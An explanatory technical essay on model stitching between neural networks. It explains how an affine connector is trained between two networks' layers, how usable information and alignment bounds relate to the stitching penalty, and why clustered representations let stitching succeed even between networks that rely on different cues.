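# Why model stitching can succeed between functionally different representations

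## How model stitching works and what its success is taken to show

Model stitching compares the internal representations of two trained neural networks. A researcher cuts each network in two, joins the front of one to the back of the other through a small map, trains only that map, and measures how well the hybrid performs the task of the network that supplied the back. When the hybrid does about as well as that network, researchers have often concluded that the two networks represent their inputs similarly. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the technique for image recognition in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, and others have since applied it to language models. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) call the usual conclusion a common belief among people who compare representations and argue that it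 is mistaken.

### Layers, activations and frozen weights

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using adjustable parameters called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the results, which are called its activations. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Freezing weights means holding them fixed while training changes something else.

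Here, a representation is the function that maps every possible input, such as an image or sentence, to a list of numbers, the activations at one layer. A network $f$ with $m$ layers is the composition $f = f_m \circ \cdots \circ f_1$, where $\circ$ means "applied after". The representation at layer $k$ is $f_{\le k}$, the first $k$ layers run in sequence. The remaining layers, $f_{>k}$, turn that representation into an answer.

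Two networks cannot simply swap parts, because training does not determine which number in a layer will respond to which pattern. Networks that detect exactly the same patterns may represent them in a different order, on different scales, or mixed together. When Lenc and Vedaldi connected the early layers of one image classifier directly to the later layers of another, the hybrid got more than 99% of the test images wrong. Model stitching therefore puts a trainable map between the two parts.

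### One stitching run

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks, a standard small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture, but they started from different random weights (initialisations) and met the training images in a different order. On average, the networks classified 91.95% of the test images correctly.

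One network is the sender and the other the receiver. Suppose the cut falls in the middle stage of both. For each image, the sender's early layers produce a 16 by 16 grid of positions with 32 numbers, called channels, at each position, and the receiver's late layers take a grid of the same shape as input. A 1×1 convolution connects them. At each position, it multiplies the 32 channel values by a 32 by 32 matrix and adds 32 constants. The matrix and constants are the same at every position, so the connector has 1,056 adjustable numbers. An unrestricted affine map (a matrix multiplication plus constants) between the 8,192 activations on either side would have more than 67 million. The 1×1 convolution cannot move information from one part of the image to another, and it has no nonlinearity.

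The researchers then freeze both halves and train the connector on the 50,000 training images, going through them 30 times. The error signal reaches the connector by passing back from the output through the receiver's frozen layers. They score the stitched network on the 10,000 test images and divide its accuracy by the intact receiver's. On ResNet-20, this relative accuracy was close to 100% at most layers. The lowest was 80%, for a cut directly after the first convolution.

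When the stitched models are transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the connector applies the same affine map to every token (a word, part of a word, or an image patch).

### The stitched loss and the stitching penalty

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, worked independently of the Budapest group and gave the measurement a formal definition. Let $r = f_{\le k}$ be the sender's representation, $g$ the receiver, $\ell$ the layer after which the receiver's late part begins, $\mathcal{S}$ the family of connectors allowed, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss such as the error rate on test images. The stitched loss is

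$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(r; g) = \inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(g_{>\ell} \circ s \circ r).$$

The infimum is the loss of the best connector in the family or, if no single connector is best, the value that ever better ones approach. The stitching penalty compares this with the loss of the intact receiver:

$$\text{penalty} = \mathcal{L}_\ell(r; g) - \mathcal{L}(g).$$

If the receiver misclassifies 8% of the test images and the stitched network 10%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

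Bansal and colleagues make a sign error when they explain the penalty. They write that the sender's representation is at least as good as the receiver's first $\ell$ layers if the penalty is "non-negative". By their own definition, a positive penalty means that the stitched network does worse than the receiver, so the condition should be a penalty of zero or less. They use the correct sign in their appendix, where a sender trained on more images gives a negative penalty and they count that in its favour.

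Researchers approximate the infimum by training a connector on the training images, then estimate the penalty on the test images. Training can settle on a poor connector, so the measured penalty tends to overstate the penalty as defined. Csiszárik and colleagues saw this happen with some randomly initialized connectors, so they describe stitched performance as a lower bound. Because training may have missed a good connector, a failed stitch is weak evidence that two networks differ, and arguments about similarity rely mostly on successful stitches.

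### Two ways to train the connector

The definition speaks of the best connector for the task, which suggests training it on the task. This is task-loss training:

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big((g_{>\ell} \circ s \circ f_{\le k})(x),\, y\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over examples, and CE the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the network gives the right class a high probability. A variant replaces $y$ with the receiver's own output $g(x)$, so the stitched network learns to imitate the receiver, including its mistakes. Csiszárik and colleagues used the variant and found that the two versions gave highly correlated results. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) distinguish the two versions and report cases where they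 behave differently.

Direct matching leaves the task out altogether. It fits the connector so that its output lies as close as possible to the receiver's own activations at the cut:

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\| (s \circ f_{\le k})(x) - g_{\le \ell}(x) \|\,\big].$$

With an affine connector and squared distances, this is ordinary linear regression and needs no iterative training. The sender's activations form a matrix $A$ and the receiver's form a matrix $B$, with one row for each position in each image. $A$ also has a column of ones for the constants. The least-squares solution is $A^{\dagger}B$, where $A^{\dagger}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse of $A$. In the ResNet-20 example, the regression has 12.8 million rows.

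Direct matching penalises every deviation from the receiver's activations, including deviations that would not affect the later layers' output, whereas task-loss training allows any activations that lead to the right answer. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching performed well below task-loss training, with accuracy collapsing at several layers, though it did fairly well at others. Most of the results that people cite as evidence of similarity between vision networks come from task-loss training.

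### Where the method came from

Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether two separately trained networks really differ or only arrange their activations differently. They called two representations $\phi$ and $\phi'$ equivalent if some map $E$ satisfies $\phi'(x) \approx E\phi(x)$ for every image $x$. They noted that if $\phi$ is invertible, so that the activations determine the image, then $E = \phi' \circ \phi^{-1}$ always works, however different the representations are, because it recovers the image and then applies $\phi'$. Finding a map therefore shows very little unless the map is simple. For $E$, they used a bank of linear filters trained on the task loss.

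Their receiver was AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time with five convolutional layers, trained on the ImageNet photographs. Its own error rate was 43%. The senders were networks of similar design trained on ImageNet, Places (a collection of scene photographs) or a mixture of both. The table gives the stitched network's percentage error on ImageNet for a cut after each convolutional layer.

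| Sender trained on | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 50 |
| ImageNet and Places | 43 | 46 | 47 | 49 | 52 |
| Places | 43 | 47 | 50 | 54 | 65 |

In today's terms, the penalty is zero at the first layer and reaches 7 points at the fifth for the ImageNet sender and 22 points for the Places sender. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic image codes that can be freely interchanged, while the fifth is more specific to its task.

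### What Bansal and colleagues concluded

Seven years later, Bansal and colleagues made bolder claims. They described two extreme views of what training does. In one, every successful network learns its own solution, with internal representations that are incompatible with any other network's. In the other, which they named the "Anna Karenina" scenario after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. They intended stitching to help decide between the two.

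They first stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their initialisation. The architectures included residual networks of several widths and depths, a plain five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, and the penalty was at most 3% at every layer. They then tested self-supervised networks, which learn their features from unlabelled images and receive only a simple classifier on top. Stitching these into an ordinary supervised network on ImageNet gave penalties of up to 5%. Better-trained senders even improved weaker receivers. For example, early layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a receiver trained on 10,000.

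They concluded from this that supervised and self-supervised training lead to similar features, and that two runs of the same training procedure yield "essentially equivalent internal representations". They also held that the test could have given a different result, because two networks with the same architecture but very different internals would fail to stitch.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, cite the 2014 and 2021 experiments as evidence that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared model of reality. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine connectors between language models by a form of direct matching. With GPT-2 small as the sender and GPT-2 medium as the receiver, the next-token prediction loss was 3.08,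 compared with 2.77 for the intact medium model. They interpret such results as support for a weak form of universality, the idea that good models learn the same features.

### The inference, step by step

According to Chen and colleagues, people claim that models encode information in a similar way if the map connecting them is simple enough. The argument has four steps.

1. The connector is too weak to solve the task by itself.
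2. The stitched network performs about as well as the intact receiver.
3. So the sender's representation already held the information that the receiver's late layers use.
4. So sender and receiver encode similar information.

The first step rests on an assumption about the connector, because, as with the invertible map, a powerful enough connector can stitch anything to anything. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) reports a general consensus that affine maps strike the right balance, being flexible enough for non-trivial translations but too simple to add much complexity. Bansal and colleagues offer two checks. They stitched from an untrained network and found high penalties, especially at late layers. They also enlarged the connector from 1×1 filters up to 9×9, and the error hardly changed. The second check gives limited reassurance, because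 if the smallest connector already brings the penalty close to zero, a larger one has little left to gain, whether the small one was merely translating or doing something more. The connector also feeds into the receiver's trained, nonlinear layers, so a map that could not classify a single image alone may need to do very little to make those layers classify correctly.

The second step is to measure the stitched model's performance, but thresholds for success differ. Smith and colleagues require test accuracy at least equal to the receiver's. Bansal and colleagues counted penalties of up to 5% as close. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitch large general-purpose vision models. They require a negligible drop and put the usual drop in earlier work at around 0 to 10%.

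The third step depends on what "the information that the receiver's late layers use" means. It can mean enough information to get the labels right, or the particular features that the receiver relies on. A good score on the task is direct evidence only of the first. Smith and colleagues give the example of two networks that identify birds from photographs, one by shape and the other by plumage. Either representation is enough to name the bird, but Smith and colleagues would not call the two representations similar, because the networks pick up different patterns in the image.

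The move to the fourth step also turns a one-way result into a two-way claim. A sender that fits into a receiver may hold much that the receiver lacks, and the reverse stitch may fail. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore makes a good connector in each direction the condition for functional similarity. One can instead defend the step by definition. *Model Stitching* (2023) uses the accuracy of the stitched network as the measure of similarity, on the ground that similar representations are those that can replace one another. This makes the fourth step true for similarity in this sense, but leaves open whether the networks respond to the same things in the input.

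The scores themselves are hardly in dispute. It is still unclear whether an affine connector is really too weak when it feeds into a trained receiver. It is also unclear whether a good score shows that the sender had the receiver's features or only enough information to recover the labels, and whether either would make the two representations alike.

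## Shared representation and recoverable task information

The claim that two networks "represent the same thing" can mean that their representations hold the same information about the task or about the input, or that the networks rely on the same cues in the input. Two networks can be alike in one of these ways but not the others.

### Three meanings of sameness

Smith and colleagues would count two networks as different if one had learned to classify birds by song and the other by appearance. Suppose both networks receive the same video clips of singing birds, but the song network uses only the soundtrack and the appearance network uses only the picture.

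If both networks identify the species correctly in every clip, each representation is enough to determine the species, so both hold the same information about the task, even though one gets it from song and the other from appearance. This can change when the networks make mistakes. Chiffchaffs and willow warblers look almost alike but sing differently, so the song network can distinguish them where the appearance network can't do so reliably. If the appearance network makes up for these errors on another pair of species, the two networks are equally accurate but hold different information about the task.

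The two networks' representations will usually also differ in the information they hold about the input. The pitch of the song is recoverable from the song network's activations but not from the appearance network's, while the colour of the wings is recoverable only from the appearance network's. This difference can shrink towards the output, where a network may have discarded almost everything except the species. If both networks keep only the species, their representations hold the same information about the clip.

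Two networks can rely on different cues, with one identifying birds by song and the other by appearance. If a wren's song is dubbed over a film of a robin, the song network classifies the bird as a wren and the appearance network classifies it as a robin. Ordinary clips could not reveal this difference, because in them the song and the appearance always belong to the same species. Two networks can also carry the same information but use it differently. Both may represent song and appearance in a middle layer, while the late layers of one use the song and those of the other use the appearance.

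Smith and colleagues care about cues because of shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on its training data only because of a coincidence in that data. Two networks with different shortcuts can do equally well on familiar data but fail on different unfamiliar inputs.

### Which meaning people intend

*Model Stitching* considers representations functionally similar if they "are used by the model(s) for the same or similar purpose(s)". It justifies its interest in this by saying that two representations that can be used for similar purposes encode similar information "in some sense". This justification shifts from how representations are used to how they can be used. Stitching tests the latter, by checking whether the receiver's late layers can use the sender's representation after a translation. The sender's own late layers may use different information in that representation.

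Bansal and colleagues sometimes consider only the information relevant to the task, and at other times the specific cues a network has learned. They count it as an advantage that stitching ignores features irrelevant to the downstream task, and they accept that the result therefore depends on the task. They turn to cues when discussing a sender that was trained on more images and improved a weaker receiver. They note that the stitch could have failed, because the weaker network might have learned only simple features, such as the presence of sky, and the stronger one only complex features, such as a furry ear, which the weaker network could not decode. They take the successful stitch as evidence against this possibility.

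Under the task meaning of "same information", a successful stitch from the song network to the appearance network correctly reflects that both representations identify the species. It is misleading only if someone infers from it that the networks use the same cues. Smith and colleagues criticize that inference, but they describe it as the belief that the networks capture the same information, a phrase that fits all three meanings. Athanasiadis and colleagues more specifically attribute the problem to invariances, which are changes in the input that leave a representation unchanged. The song network is invariant to a change of plumage and the appearance network is not, but standard stitching does not detect this difference.

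The dispute is therefore partly about which meaning people intend and partly about whether they keep to the task meaning when they draw conclusions. Bansal and colleagues did not always keep to it.

### Usable information

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, by Antonio Almudévar and Alfonso Ortega, defines the task and input meanings exactly. It builds on the concept of usable information from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). Shannon's mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is the amount by which observing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the cipher, but they are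 useless to anyone who cannot break it.

Usable information takes the observer's limits into account. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors. Each predictor $f$ receives either a value $z$ or no observation at all, written $\varnothing$, and returns a probability distribution over $Y$. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

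$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[z](y)\big].$$

The usable information, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y)$, is how far this loss falls below the lowest loss the same family can reach without any observation.

Xu and colleagues also require what they call optional ignorance, which means that if some member of the family can make a prediction, the family must also have a member that makes that prediction for every input. An observer can then always ignore $Z$, so usable information is never negative. Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, and it equals the variance that a linear regression explains if $\mathcal{V}$ contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size.

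For example, let $Z$ consist of two independent fair coin flips, and let $Y$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. $Z$ carries one bit of Shannon information about $Y$, but a logistic regression on the two flips can do no better than guess, so the linearly usable information is zero. Adding a processing step that computes whether the flips differ raises the linearly usable information to one bit. No processing of $Z$ can raise the Shannon information, but it can raise the usable information, and the layers of a trained network do this when they make classes easier to separate.

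Comparing two representations requires a conditional measure, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid W)$, of the information about $Y$ that $Z$ adds to $W$. It equals the drop in the lowest achievable loss in predicting $Y$ when an observer who already has $W$ also receives $Z$.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) estimates this for language models by training two small classifiers. One receives $W$ and $Z$ side by side, and the other receives $W$ with zeros in place of $Z$. The estimate is the difference in their performance. The paper describes a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Alone, this representation predicts part of speech worse than the word's identity does, but it adds information that the word's identity lacks.

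### When a perfect stitch means equal task information

Write $Z_1$ for the sender's representation, $Z_2$ for the receiver's, and $h_2$ for the receiver's late layers, also called its head. Almudévar and Ortega call $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ functionally similar with respect to a task $Y$ if neither adds anything about $Y$ to the other:

$$I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(Y; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0.$$

They call a stitch perfect if the stitched network's cross-entropy matches the intact receiver's, though their proofs also count a lower cross-entropy as perfect. They then state that when $h_2$ is Bayes-optimal (it gives the true probability of each label given $Z_2$), a perfect stitch from $Z_1$ into $Z_2$ exists if and only if $Z_1$ is sufficient. Sufficient here means that $Z_2$ adds nothing about $Y$ once $Z_1$ is known. Applying this in both directions would make functional similarity equivalent to the existence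 of perfect stitches each way.

Sufficiency implies a perfect stitch. Suppose that for each value of $Z_1$, the connector picks a value of $Z_2$ at random, in proportion to how often the two occur together. Since $Z_2$ has no further bearing on the label once $Z_1$ is known, the stitched network would do as well on average as the receiver. A connector that always picks the best of these values can do no worse. This argument assumes that the connector can be any function. An affine connector may be unable to make the right choices, so $Z_1$ may still contain the information when an affine stitch fails.

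The other direction does not hold as stated. Almudévar and Ortega show that a perfect stitch implies $H(Y \mid Z_1) \le H(Y \mid Z_2)$, meaning the sender leaves no more uncertainty about the label than the receiver does. They conclude that $Z_2$ adds nothing to $Z_1$, but this does not follow, because two representations can leave the same amount of uncertainty and lead to errors on different inputs.

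In an example with two equally common species, the song network's representation and the appearance network's each indicate the right species in 90% of clips, with independent errors. Each representation alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the species. A connector that copies one indication into the place of the other gives a perfect stitch in both directions. Yet the two representations together leave only 0.26 bits, so each adds 0.21 bits to the other, and they are not functionally similar by Almudévar and Ortega's definition.

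The conclusion is safe if $Z_1$ settles the label, because then there is nothing left to add. More generally,

$$I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) \;\le\; H(Y \mid Z_1) \;\le\; \text{cross-entropy of the stitched network}.$$

The stitched network's loss itself limits how much label information the sender could be missing, not how close that loss is to the receiver's. The distinction hardly matters for networks that classify nearly every image correctly. But with a receiver like Lenc and Vedaldi's AlexNet, which got 43% of its images wrong, the two representations could hold substantially different information about the labels even if the penalty is zero.

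The assumption that the receiver's head is optimal also matters. If $Z_2$ determines the species but $h_2$ still misclassifies one clip in ten, a sender with much less information than $Z_2$ can match the receiver's accuracy. Frozen late layers are not always optimal on the data used for stitching. In one of Smith and colleagues' tests, a network stitched to itself scored higher than the same network intact, which could not happen if its late layers were making the best use of what they received.

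### The stitching penalty as conditional information

Real connectors are far from unlimited, so Almudévar and Ortega restate the result in terms of usable information. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ with two kinds of predictor: the receiver's head $h_2$ applied to $Z_2$, and the stitched predictors $h_2 \circ s$ applied to $Z_1$, one for each permitted connector $s$. Let $L_{\text{stitch}}$ be the lowest cross-entropy that a stitched predictor can reach and $L_{\text{rec}}$ the intact receiver's. With only $Z_1$ available, the best achievable loss is $L_{\text{stitch}}$. With both representations available, the observer may use whichever predictor is better, and the best loss is the smaller of the two numbers. Hence

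$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = L_{\text{stitch}} - \min(L_{\text{stitch}}, L_{\text{rec}}) = \max(0,\; L_{\text{stitch}} - L_{\text{rec}}).$$

This is the stitching penalty measured in cross-entropy, with negative values set to zero. Task-loss training therefore minimises a conditional usable information.

The identity is correct, but it follows directly from the choice of family, which contains no predictor that uses both representations together. Hewitt and colleagues give their classifier both. In the two-species example, Almudévar and Ortega's quantity is zero, while Hewitt and colleagues' is 0.21 bits because a logistic regression can combine the two indications. A penalty of zero therefore shows that the sender's representation can replace the receiver's without loss, but not that the receiver's has nothing to add.

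Almudévar and Ortega score a pair of representations by dividing the stitched network's accuracy by the intact receiver's, doing the same in the opposite direction, and keeping the lower value. A pair that scores 0.98 one way and 0.60 the other gets 0.60. The two directions often gave different scores in their experiments. They illustrate the asymmetry with a single network layer. The layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself can serve as the connector, but they expect the reverse to fail because the layer loses information. By their definition, however, only the loss of information about the label matters, so a layer that discards only irrelevant detail should stitch in both directions.

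### From coarse labels to the whole input

Similarity on one task carries over to any coarser task. Let $Y$ be the species and $Y' = g(Y)$ the genus, which the species determines. Processing the label cannot create information about it, so

$$0 \le I(g(Y); Z_2 \mid Z_1) \le I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = 0,$$

and the same holds with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ exchanged. The implication does not run from coarse to fine. Two representations may both settle the genus while only one of them separates the species within it.

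The theorem's guarantee does not cover an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They trained a sender network on CIFAR-10 images only to tell animals from objects, then stitched it into a receiver trained on all ten classes. Through the first half of the network, the sender's layers worked as well as the receiver's own. Those layers must have held much information that the two-way task did not require.

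Almudévar and Ortega also state the result for restricted families, provided that the family still contains each predictor after its output is coarsened. Their proof has a gap because it infers equal average loss on the genus from equal average loss on the species. A stitched network and an intact receiver can do equally well on species while one mostly confuses birds within a genus and the other mostly confuses birds across genera, and only confusions across genera count as errors when the task is to name the genus. The unrestricted theorem avoids this problem because it assumes zero conditional information rather than equal losses. The restricted version still held up well in their tests on images with 100 fine and 20 coarse classes, where scores on the coarse task were almost never lower.

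The finest task of all is to reconstruct the input $X$, and Almudévar and Ortega define representational similarity as functional similarity on that task:

$$I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(X; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0.$$

For ordinary networks, whose activations depend only on the input, this means each representation can be computed from the other. Predicting a label that is a function of the input is a coarser task than identifying the input, so representational similarity implies functional similarity on every such task.

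The reverse implication fails, and two variables per representation are enough to show it. Let the species $Y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Let $A$ be $+1$ if there is wind noise on the soundtrack and $-1$ if not, and let $B$ be $+1$ if the bird faces left and $-1$ if it faces right. All three are independent, and both values of each are equally likely. Suppose that

$$Z_1 = (Y, A), \qquad Z_2 = (Y, B),$$

and that both heads read only the first number. The two representations share the label and nothing else. Each settles the species, so they are functionally similar. The linear connector

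$$s(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} z$$

keeps the label, replaces the other number with zero, and stitches them perfectly in both directions. But $I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$ is one bit, because nothing in $Z_1$ indicates which way the bird is facing. The best linear prediction of $Z_2$ from $Z_1$ explains half of its variance. With nine more such irrelevant variables on each side it would explain an eleventh, and the stitch would still be perfect.

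### What "functional" leaves out

Functional similarity in this sense concerns the information available to an ideal head, so it does not imply that two networks give the same answers. Two networks could have identical representations, and therefore be functionally similar on every task, while their late layers give opposite answers.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) find that networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions, and vice versa. They use "function" to mean the map that a network actually computes. They study networks with two linear layers, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, where $W_1 x$ is the hidden representation. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves every output unchanged but can distort the hidden representation. The representation is so unconstrained that in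 one optimal solution they found, the hidden activations for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant. A linear connector can undo the change from $Q$, so stitching is correctly insensitive to it. But the hidden layer may also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, if $W_2$ cancels them. Two networks can therefore compute the same function while their hidden layers hold different information about the input.

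A network can perform well without organising its hidden layer around the task. Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights forces this organisation, but low error on new data and robustness to noise in the input do not.

### Bounding the stitching error by alignment

The implications so far concern exact similarity, and near-similarity is less reliable. Suppose the receiver's representation is $Z_2 = (0.1\,Y, B)$, its head multiplies the first number by ten, and the sender's representation contains only $B$. A linear map from the sender then explains 99% of the variance in $Z_2$ but carries no information about the label $Y$.

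Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a bound that covers such cases. They measure loss by squared error and assume that the receiver's head is Lipschitz with constant $\kappa$, meaning that a change in its input changes its output by at most $\kappa$ times as much. Let $R_{\text{rec}}$ be the receiver's loss, $R_{\text{stitch}}$ the lowest loss of a stitched network with a linear connector, and $D$ the mean squared error that remains after the best linear prediction of $Z_2$ from $Z_1$. Their bound is equivalent to

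$$\sqrt{R_{\text{stitch}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{R_{\text{rec}}} + \kappa \sqrt{D}.$$

The proof uses the connector that direct matching would give. Its root-mean-square error in reproducing the receiver's own activations is $\sqrt{D}$. The head multiplies this error by at most $\kappa$, and the receiver's own error is added. The best connector for the task can do no worse. In the example, $D = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 10$, so the bound allows a squared error of 1, the same as always guessing zero. The bound is too loose to be informative when the Lipschitz constant is very large, as it can be in deep networks.

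Insulla and colleagues present this as a bound in terms of kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common index of representational similarity, is the version that first subtracts the mean activations. With $\Sigma_{12} = \mathbb{E}[Z_1 Z_2^{\top}]$, and $\Sigma_{11}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$ defined likewise, the two quantities are

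$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\|\Sigma_{12}\|_F^2}{\|\Sigma_{11}\|_F\,\|\Sigma_{22}\|_F}, \qquad D = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_{22} - \Sigma_{12}^{\top}\Sigma_{11}^{-1}\Sigma_{12}\big).$$

CKA and the bound depend on the same covariances but weight them differently, so one cannot insert a CKA score directly into the bound. Stitching must still succeed when $D$ is small and the head is not too sensitive.

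Insulla and colleagues note that the converse fails. With $Z_1 = (Y, A)$ and $Z_2 = (Y, B)$, the stitched loss is zero, but $D = 1$ because the sender cannot predict $B$ at all. A low stitching error therefore does not limit how far apart the representations can be.

They also prove a result for receivers whose late part is a single linear layer, as when the cut falls just before the output. The stitched network then computes $W_2 S Z_1$, where $Z_1$ is the sender's representation, $S$ is the connector and $W_2$ is the receiver's last layer. If the rows of $W_2$ are linearly independent, $S$ can be chosen to make $W_2 S$ equal to any matrix of the right size. The best stitched loss is then the best loss that any linear readout of the sender's representation could achieve on the task, and the receiver's weights don't affect it. Stitching at that point therefore measures how well the labels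 can be linearly recovered from the sender and doesn't measure anything about the receiver's representation.

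## Why a linear connector can be enough

When the cut falls earlier than the last layer, the connector has to produce activations that several nonlinear layers can classify correctly. Smith and colleagues think their most surprising stitches worked largely because the sender's representations were well clustered, with the activations for each class close together and far from those of other classes. The connector then only has to map each cluster to activations that the receiver classifies correctly.

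### Moving the class centres

Suppose there are $K$ classes and the sender's activations for class $k$ scatter around a centre $c_k$. For each class, we choose a target $t_k$ in the receiver's space, such as the receiver's activations for an image of that class that it classifies correctly. The connector should satisfy $A c_k + b = t_k$ for every $k$.

Such a map exists for any choice of targets if the centres are affinely independent, meaning that no centre lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. Three points are affinely independent if they don't all lie on one line, and four points are if they don't all lie in one plane. $K$ centres can be affinely independent only in a space with at least $K-1$ dimensions, so ten classes need at least nine.

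To construct the map, measure everything from the last centre. Let $U$ be the matrix with columns $c_1 - c_K, \ldots, c_{K-1} - c_K$, and let $V$ hold the corresponding differences between targets. Affine independence makes the columns of $U$ linearly independent, so $U^{\top}U$ has an inverse, and one can set

$$A = V (U^{\top}U)^{-1}U^{\top}, \qquad b = t_K - A c_K.$$

Then $AU = V$, so $A$ maps each difference between centres to the corresponding difference between targets. The constant $b$ puts the last centre on its target, so the other centres land on their targets too.

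Real activations lie near the centres, not on them. Write one as $c_k + \eta$, where the noise $\eta$ has length at most $e$. The connector sends it to $t_k + A\eta$. The largest singular value of $A$, written $\sigma_{\max}(A)$, is the greatest factor by which $A$ can lengthen a vector, so the result lies within $\sigma_{\max}(A)\,e$ of the target. Let the receiver's margin $m$ be a distance such that the receiver gives the right class to everything closer than $m$ to a target. The stitched network then makes no errors if

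$$\sigma_{\max}(A)\, e < m.$$

The sender's geometry affects the bound on how much $A$ can stretch the space, $\sigma_{\max}(A) \le \sigma_{\max}(V)/\sigma_{\min}(U)$. If the centres are nearly affinely dependent, the smallest singular value of $U$ is small, and the map may have to stretch the space so much that the noise crosses the margin. But $A$ removes any noise at right angles to all the differences between centres, so with ten classes, noise remains in only nine directions, however many dimensions the sender has.

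The derivation doesn't depend on why the clusters formed. If the song network gathers all wren clips around one point and the appearance network gathers them around another, an affine map can send the first point to the second, and do the same for the other species. A different affine map could just as well send the wren cluster to the robin target. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten centres to ten targets, and the construction works for all of them. This helps explain how Smith and colleagues could stitch networks with shifted labels, and even clusters of random noise.

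An affine connector can succeed even if it is too simple to classify raw images, because the sender has already grouped the images into clusters and the receiver already has regions in its activation space that lead to each answer.

### An example in the plane

Let the sender and receiver both have two activations and three classes, with centres at $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ in both networks. The receiver assigns each point to the nearest centre. The connector should send each class to the next one's centre, and the third to the first. The only affine map that does this is

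$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The map sends $(0,0)$ to $(4,0)$, $(4,0)$ to $(0,4)$, and $(0,4)$ to $(0,0)$. The triangle has unequal sides, so the map can't be a pure rotation and has to stretch some directions. If $A$ is the map's linear part, the eigenvalues of $A^{\top}A$ are $(3 \pm \sqrt{5})/2$, and the square root of the larger one is $\sigma_{\max}(A) \approx 1.62$.

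The closest centres are 4 apart, so the receiver's margin is 2. Noise shorter than $2/1.62 \approx 1.24$ never causes an error. For example, the point $(1,0)$ in the first cluster goes to $(3,1)$, which is still nearest to $(4,0)$. The bound is slightly lower than it needs to be, because the direction that $A$ stretches most doesn't point straight at a boundary. The shortest noise that reaches a boundary has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. It moves the first cluster's centre to $(1,1)$, which the connector sends to $(2,1)$, equally far from two of the receiver's centres.

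### Random centres in many dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, centres can be affinely independent without careful arrangement. Take two vectors whose $n$ coordinates are independent random numbers with mean zero and the same variance. Their inner product is a sum of $n$ independent terms with mean zero, so its typical size grows like $\sqrt{n}$, while the product of their lengths grows like $n$. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 3,136 dimensions, that is about 0.018, which puts the angle about one degree from a right angle.

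Smith and colleagues used 3,136 dimensions for one set of artificial clusters, but drew each coordinate of a centre uniformly between 0 and 1. Two such centres are only about 41 degrees apart, far from orthogonal, because the coordinates of each average about one half. Subtracting one half from every coordinate makes the centres nearly orthogonal, and the constants in an affine map can account for this shift.

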